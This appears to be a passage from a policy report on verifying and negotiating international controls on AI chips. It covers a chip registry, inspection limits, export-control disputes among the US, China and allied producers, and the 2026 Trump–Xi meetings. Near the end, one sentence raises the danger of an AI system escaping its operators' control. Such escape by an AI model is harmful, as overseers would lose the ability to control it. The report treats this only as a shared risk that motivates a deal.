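Suppose that the state owns 1,050,000 chips but declares only 1,000,000, all at their registered locations. Inspectors would find nothing wrong in 300 checks, or even if they checked all 1,000,000, because the other 50,000 are not on their list. The 95 per cent figure applies only to declared chips. Iraq passed its nuclear inspections before 1991 for the same reason.

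To find undeclared chips, inspectors need information from a source other than the state, and the best source would be the manufacturers. If their records showed 1,050,000 chips going to the country and the state had declared fewer, inspectors would easily see the gap. Checking these records would not reveal chips from a secret factory, and it would be much less reliable for chips sold before the registry began or smuggled in from elsewhere.

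Otherwise the search for hidden chips would depend on intelligence agencies, electricity records and people willing to report what they had seen. Scher and colleagues would offer these witnesses asylum. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their treaty sets its limit at 16 H100s, so it would require governments to declare many groups of chips that nobody could be confident of finding.

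### How far chips resemble uranium

In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips exactly, which they cannot do with plutonium in powder or liquid form. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Large data centres are also easy to see, and by 2030 the biggest training runs could use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people by Belfield's estimate.

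Border guards can detect uranium and plutonium with instruments because both are radioactive, but a crate of AI chips gives off nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics.

An agency would not need to watch all chips, which critics say is impossible because chips are ordinary commercial goods used by banks, hospitals and armies. Belfield cites a 2024 estimate that the most advanced AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and chemical inspectors already deal with thousands of private companies. Confidentiality is a bigger difficulty than the number of chips or companies, because banks and armies will not want foreign inspectors near their data. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer visits at sensitive sites, but military data centres are also where a rival would most suspect cheating.

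Chips also become obsolete quickly, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because countries have to keep buying chips and so have to keep following the rules. Sales are also growing so fast that new chips soon outweigh old ones. This argument works well if the aim is to stop rule-breakers from catching up with the leaders. But ten thousand old H100s can still train a forbidden model, so it works poorly if the aim is a ban. As Scher and colleagues point out, a ban depends on the number of untracked chips, however small their share.

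The most serious objection is that AI needs less and less computing power. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, about eight kilograms, will be the same in 2040 as it is today, but Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 120 in four years. Intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they might well miss one with 120. If progress were faster, the job would fit in a site that small even sooner.

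Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year, but they would soon be inspecting small companies and universities. The draft treaty would instead restrict the research itself. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a new training method may begin as an idea in one person's head, and interviews would not reveal the work of AI systems, which now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. It is more realistic to treat chip controls as a way to gain some years. A treaty on those terms would need an expiry date or a regular review, and governments would have to decide in advance how to use the time.

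Unlike uranium, chips can be used remotely, so a customer in Brazil can rent one in France. Inspectors can still monitor the building where the chip is kept, whoever the customer is, and cloud companies can report unusually large jobs. This works less well if a customer spreads the training over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained fairly small models across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it was unclear whether the method could keep up with the largest data centres. Cloud companies would have to share information with one another to notice such a job, but today they compete for the same customers.

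Finally, chip controls do little about existing models. Gomes notes that people can download capable models and run them on ordinary computers, where data centre inspectors cannot detect them. Gomes also argues that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes users towards smugglers and unsupervised services, and favours an international body that both monitors hardware and provides wide access to AI. This supports giving an agency the IAEA's double role of inspecting and helping. A country that gets computing time through the agency has less reason to look for it elsewhere, and risks losing it if it cheats.

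Some critics reject the IAEA as a model because they think it has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments judge it a success, particularly at building agreement on standards. Its success in North Korea and Iran was more limited, because it noticed discrepancies but depended on governments to act on them. A chip agency would have the same weakness and would also have to keep pace with an industry that changes much faster.

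### Starting with the register

Governments could start a registry sooner than any other part of these plans. Ansari recommends that they begin coordinating on one now, along with identity checks on large buyers of computing power, and warns against passing laws that rely on devices nobody has built. A registry would be useful under any of the designs, and a state could join without accepting a limit on training or a foreign inspector.

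The founding members could be the home governments of the companies that design and make the chips. The United States could contribute Nvidia's sales records to the registry, and Taiwan could contribute TSMC's production figures through an agreement between agencies, without joining a treaty. These records would not include Huawei's chips, which China would have to add itself. Its willingness to do so depends on its wider dispute with the United States. For now, Huawei's output is small enough that the registry would cover most new computing power without it.

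The members would also have to decide who could read the entries, which could reveal Nvidia's customers to its competitors and the location of a country's chips to an enemy's army. Inspectors could hold the full records and publish only national totals.

Delaying a registry of new chips would make oversight harder. At the present rate of growth, a registry that opened a year from now would leave about two and a half times as much computing power unrecorded as one that opened today.

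## Why the producer states do not agree

A chip registry or treaty would most need the consent of the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. These governments disagree largely because controls hurt some of them more than others. The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI, its allies also want to keep their Chinese customers, and China wants the controls lifted. China has responded to American chip controls with controls on minerals, and each government has since offered to relax its restrictions if the other does the same. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but did not settle their dispute over chips.

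### What each government wants and could lose

The sales figures below come from different years between 2024 and 2026, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Government | Main aim | Its firms' sales in China | Cost of strict common controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep its lead in AI | Nvidia: about $17 billion a year before the 2025 restrictions; largest toolmakers: about a third of revenue | Remaining sales, and the freedom to change policy alone |
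| China | End the controls and make its own chips | It is the main buyer | Foreign machines, repairs and memory |
| Taiwan | Keep TSMC's best factories at home and American protection | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue | Few sales, but some control over its main industry |
| Japan | Keep both the American alliance and its toolmakers' customers | About two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's revenue | Machine sales, and possibly Chinese minerals |
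| South Korea | Keep its memory factories in China running | About half of the country's chip exports, counting Hong Kong | Memory sales, and much of the value of those factories |
| Netherlands | Decide ASML's licences itself | About a fifth of ASML's revenue | Up to about €9 billion of sales a year |

ASML (2026) expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales, which it forecasts at €43–45 billion. China's share of its machine sales, which exclude servicing, was 41 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to ictbusiness.biz's *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. Machine sales in 2025 were €24.5 billion (ASML, *Financial performance*), so Chinese customers bought about €8.1 billion worth. China's share has fallen mainly because other customers are buying more. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the MATCH Act, the American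 bill on allied chipmaking tools, could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, which is most of its Chinese business.

The Dutch government has tightened its own export controls several times since 2023, so it objects less to limits on China than to Washington setting them. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. The outlet is owned by the Chinese state and has an interest in publicising the dispute, but Dutch ministers have made the same point at home.

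Japan has more to fear from retaliation. In 2023, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that depend on Chinese customers (Park 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). They had a precedent in 2010, when Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat captain whom Japan had arrested.

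South Korea depends on American approval because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory chips in China, in factories that need American machines and parts. Both companies had standing permission to send equipment there until the end of 2025, but the United States now approves shipments one year at a time. If the approvals stopped, the factories would gradually become outdated, and the companies could not move them.

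Taiwan would lose few sales from controls on chip exports to China, because most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers. In June 2025 Taiwan began requiring its exporters to get a licence to supply Huawei and SMIC. Its main disagreement is with the United States, which wants more of TSMC's production in Arizona. Many Taiwanese think that other countries' dependence on factories in Taiwan gives them a reason to defend the island, and fear that moving production abroad would weaken that reason.

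The American government is itself divided. Many members of Congress want tighter controls, while the Treasury wants trade with China to continue in most goods. China would be the target of the controls its rivals want, so it could accept common rules only if it got something in return, such as access to foreign chipmaking machines and memory chips.

### How backfilling works

Suppose countries A and B each sell 30 chipmaking machines a year to a third country. A stops selling for security reasons. B's factories can make 24 more machines, so B now sells 54.

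| | A sells | B sells | The buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Only A stops | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A stops selling alone, it loses 30 sales but the buyer loses only six of its 60 machines, so A gives up five sales for every machine it keeps from the buyer. If both countries stop, each loses 30 sales and the buyer loses all 60 machines, which is one machine for each lost sale. But once A has stopped, B would lose 54 sales by joining, compared with 30 before A acted.

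If each machine earns a profit of €20 million, A loses €600 million by giving up 30 sales on its own. The buyer gets only six fewer machines, so A loses €100 million for each machine the buyer does not get. Compensating B for 54 sales would cost A another €1.08 billion but keep another 54 machines from the buyer, which would lower A's average cost to €28 million a machine. A country that cares enough about the buyer's technology to act alone should therefore be willing to pay its competitor to join.

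A could instead threaten B with a loss of more than €1.08 billion, perhaps by withholding parts that B's machines need. The threat would cost A less if B gave in, but it would give B a reason to design machines without A's parts. The agreement would also need checking, because once both countries had stopped, the first to cheat could win up to 54 sales a year.

The example fits etching and deposition, where American and Japanese firms sell rival machines, better than EUV lithography, where no other firm can replace ASML. B may also need a year or two to expand its factories. If both countries stop selling, the buyer's own toolmakers gain a market for 60 machines a year with no foreign competition, so even a perfect agreement may only delay the buyer.

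In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company. American officials had reportedly asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's sales. The South Korean government left the decision to the companies, and it had no obvious reason to ask them to turn down business when the United States was offering nothing in return.

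### Should Washington pay its allies?

Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the United States should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its AI export controls impose on allied economies. The United States cannot slow China much alone, because companies in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make memory chips and chipmaking machines that it cannot replace. Allied governments may share American aims but still find cooperation hard to sustain when their companies depend on Chinese customers. Park adds that cooperation becomes even harder when American policy looks uncertain.

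ASML's operating profit was 34.6 per cent of sales in 2025. At that margin, losing all €9 billion of its Chinese sales would reduce its profit by roughly €3 billion a year. That is a large sum for the Dutch government but a small one compared with American spending on AI.

The actual loss could be lower now, because ASML cannot keep up with demand. It plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by about 30 per cent in 2027 and again in 2028, so other customers would probably take many of the machines that China could not buy. ASML could not replace lost servicing work this way, because it cannot move a repair contract in Shanghai to Taiwan. Compensation would therefore cost much less during a boom than during a slump.

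The United States could also compensate allies without paying companies directly, by lowering tariffs on allied goods, ordering more equipment for factories it subsidises, or giving South Korean plants in China multi-year permission to import parts. The exemption from the foreign direct product rule that Japan and the Netherlands received in 2024 did not replace any lost sales.

Compensation would be a better basis for a lasting agreement than penalties, which Congress seems to prefer, as the MATCH Act shows. Penalties work only while allied companies need American parts, and they have already united several European governments against the bill. Compensation is still open to good objections, since companies would exaggerate their losses, and American toolmakers, which have given up Chinese sales without compensation, would ask why their Dutch competitor deserved any.

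### China's controls on minerals

Gallium and germanium are used in chip components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment, and antimony in flame retardants, batteries and some weapons, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Several are used to make the strong magnets in electric motors, including the motors in chipmaking machines.

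China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to its Entity List. The next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

The most direct exchange came in 2025. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, some carmakers outside China ran out of magnets and had to stop production. In May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, citing security. It lifted that restriction in July in return for China's agreement to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

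In October 2025, ten days after the United States adopted the ownership rule that applied to Nexperia, China announced that it also planned to require licences for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Chinese officials would have examined sales for advanced chip production case by case. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and both governments suspended their new rules for a year.

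China has since extended its side of the truce twice, with different end dates. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October rules by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports a similar extension on 24 November for gallium, germanium and antimony.

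| Chinese measure | Began or announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
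| Wider rare earth rules, covering some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce also covers tariffs and blacklists. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), China continues to suspend an extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods, though it still charges 10 per cent. It has also held off measures against 11 American companies on its "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export control list.

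Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who sees the latest extension as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But a two-month suspension lets China restore the ban quickly, so American buyers have a strong reason to stockpile and look for other suppliers. The arrangement also does little for American allies. In January 2026, during a quarrel over Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods for military purposes, and its truce with Washington does not cover that ban.

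China is unlikely to give up its mineral controls in an agreement that leaves American chip controls in place. A wider agreement could cover both, with each side promising to give notice before cutting off supplies. That would also protect allied manufacturers, who suffer from such cut-offs but have no part in the negotiations.

### American reversals and what they do to trust

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, so that it could sell to China within US export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August the government was approving sales again in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds. The government later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, but in November 2026 it restricted access to rented chips.

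Some of these changes are defensible. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip when the United States allowed its sale, and Chinese developers who use American chips have less reason to improve Huawei's. A chipmaking machine also strengthens China's chip industry for longer than a chip does, which is a fair reason to treat ASML more strictly than Nvidia. But Dutch ministers have to explain to voters why ASML should stop repairing old machines while Nvidia can sell H200s and the US Treasury collects its 25 per cent tariff. That makes it harder to present the controls as a shared sacrifice for security.

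The H200 has not sold well in China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips. American policy may also have contributed, because a Chinese company that bases its products on the H200 risks losing its supply the next time the policy changes. An offer of access is therefore now worth less to China in any negotiation.

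Chatham House argues that these changes disrupt industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which need a stable American position to follow. It advises middle powers to be careful about depending for their security on AI systems that they do not control. Even the usual process for making rules has become less predictable. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said of the November rule, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

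Congress could also undo what a president promises. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access to chips under export controls, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). A treaty would bind later presidents more firmly, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An agreement a president makes alone is easier to reach, but foreign governments have good reason to trust it less.

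### Taiwan's place in a treaty

China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, and none of the other chip-producing countries recognises Taiwan as a state. If China joined a chip treaty, it might claim that its signature covered Taiwan too, and that Beijing should declare TSMC's factories to the inspectors. Taiwan's government would reject that claim. But if the treaty let Taiwan sign as a state, China would stay out. If the treaty left Taiwan out altogether, inspectors would not get the factory records for most of the world's advanced AI chips.

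Taiwan could take part in a chip treaty without anyone having to decide whether it is a state, as it already does in a Pacific fisheries treaty. Under the convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific, in force since 2004, a "fishing entity" can accept the rules in writing and take part in decisions. Taiwan, which has one of the world's largest tuna fleets, belongs to the convention's commission as Chinese Taipei, alongside China. A chip treaty could create a similar category for "chipmaking entities", which would give Taiwan duties and a vote. The existing nuclear inspections in Taiwan are a weaker precedent, because they give it no vote at the IAEA.

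But chip factories hold far more sensitive information than fishing boats. TSMC's production records would show which companies and armed forces had ordered chips, and Taiwan would not want Chinese officials to see them. Taiwan would also want the right to reject individual inspectors, as states can under nuclear safeguards agreements. China might accept these limits if the same rules protected Huawei and SMIC from American inspectors, but both sides would then know less about each other's factories.

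Taiwan has its own reasons to seek a formal role. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, but the episode showed that it too may use chip supplies for a diplomatic purpose. A treaty that covered Taiwan's factories without giving it a vote would reduce that leverage, and its government would want something in exchange.

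### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

After Trump and Xi first met in Beijing in May, the two governments set up a Board of Trade. The board deals with goods that neither government considers strategic, so advanced chips fall outside its main business.

Before their second meeting, in Washington, Bessent announced on 23 September that the Busan truce would run until 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that he wanted to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He also said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on other farm products.

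The two leaders then held a three-day summit. On 26 September their governments announced a channel for communicating about serious AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel does not limit what either country can build. The governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists other results, including a deal on American coal and a working group on agriculture, but none of them changed the chip controls.

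The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The US Commerce Department had announced its rule on rented chips three days earlier. American officials said beforehand that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). In a speech on 18 November, Xi had called for closer coordination on AI among Asia-Pacific economies.

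*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi talked for about an hour and were friendly in public, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, suggested that both governments might prefer farm trade because it offers quicker results and could build trust. Bessent said the leaders did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy.

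Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with the tariff cuts and the future of the truce still undecided. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations. China did not end the truce over the November rule, and five days after the Shenzhen meeting it extended its suspension of the mineral ban. For now, both governments therefore seem willing to keep the chip dispute separate from the rest of their trade.

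### Could fear of advanced AI produce a deal?

One reason for hope is that some dangers threaten both countries. An AI system that escaped its operators' control, or helped terrorists make a biological weapon, could harm China as much as the United States. Neither government can prevent this alone, because it might start in the other's laboratories. The two have also begun to agree on limits. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, extends that idea to other major military action.

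A chip agreement could follow the logic of the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the United States and China wanted to keep large numbers of advanced chips from criminal groups or unstable states. Such an agreement would preserve their lead over everyone else, so they might accept it more easily than limits on themselves. Countries without chips would probably resent it for the same reason.

The same fear can also encourage a race. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way responds to a threatening Chinese model by buying more chips. The promises made so far have also required little of either side. Neither has had to switch off a data centre, and neither can readily check whether a human took part in the other's military decisions.

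Chip limits would require much greater sacrifices, and the United States and China start from very different positions. According to the UN panel, the United States has five times China's capacity in the largest known AI computing clusters. A freeze would make that advantage permanent, which China would be very unlikely to accept. Equal limits would require the United States to switch off four-fifths of its capacity, and the Senate would not approve that. A cap on the size of individual training runs would treat the two countries more equally, but most of the tools for checking compliance are not ready.

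Rivalry will therefore probably prevent an agreement on chip numbers for some years, but it may not prevent one on sharing information. The incident channel could lead the two governments to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and then to tell each other which data centres run their most powerful systems. Both steps would be useful even if export controls did not change.

A frightening accident could speed up an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later. If a chip treaty followed the 2026 incident channel by the same interval, it would open for signature in about 2031. By then, China may be making its own advanced lithography machines.
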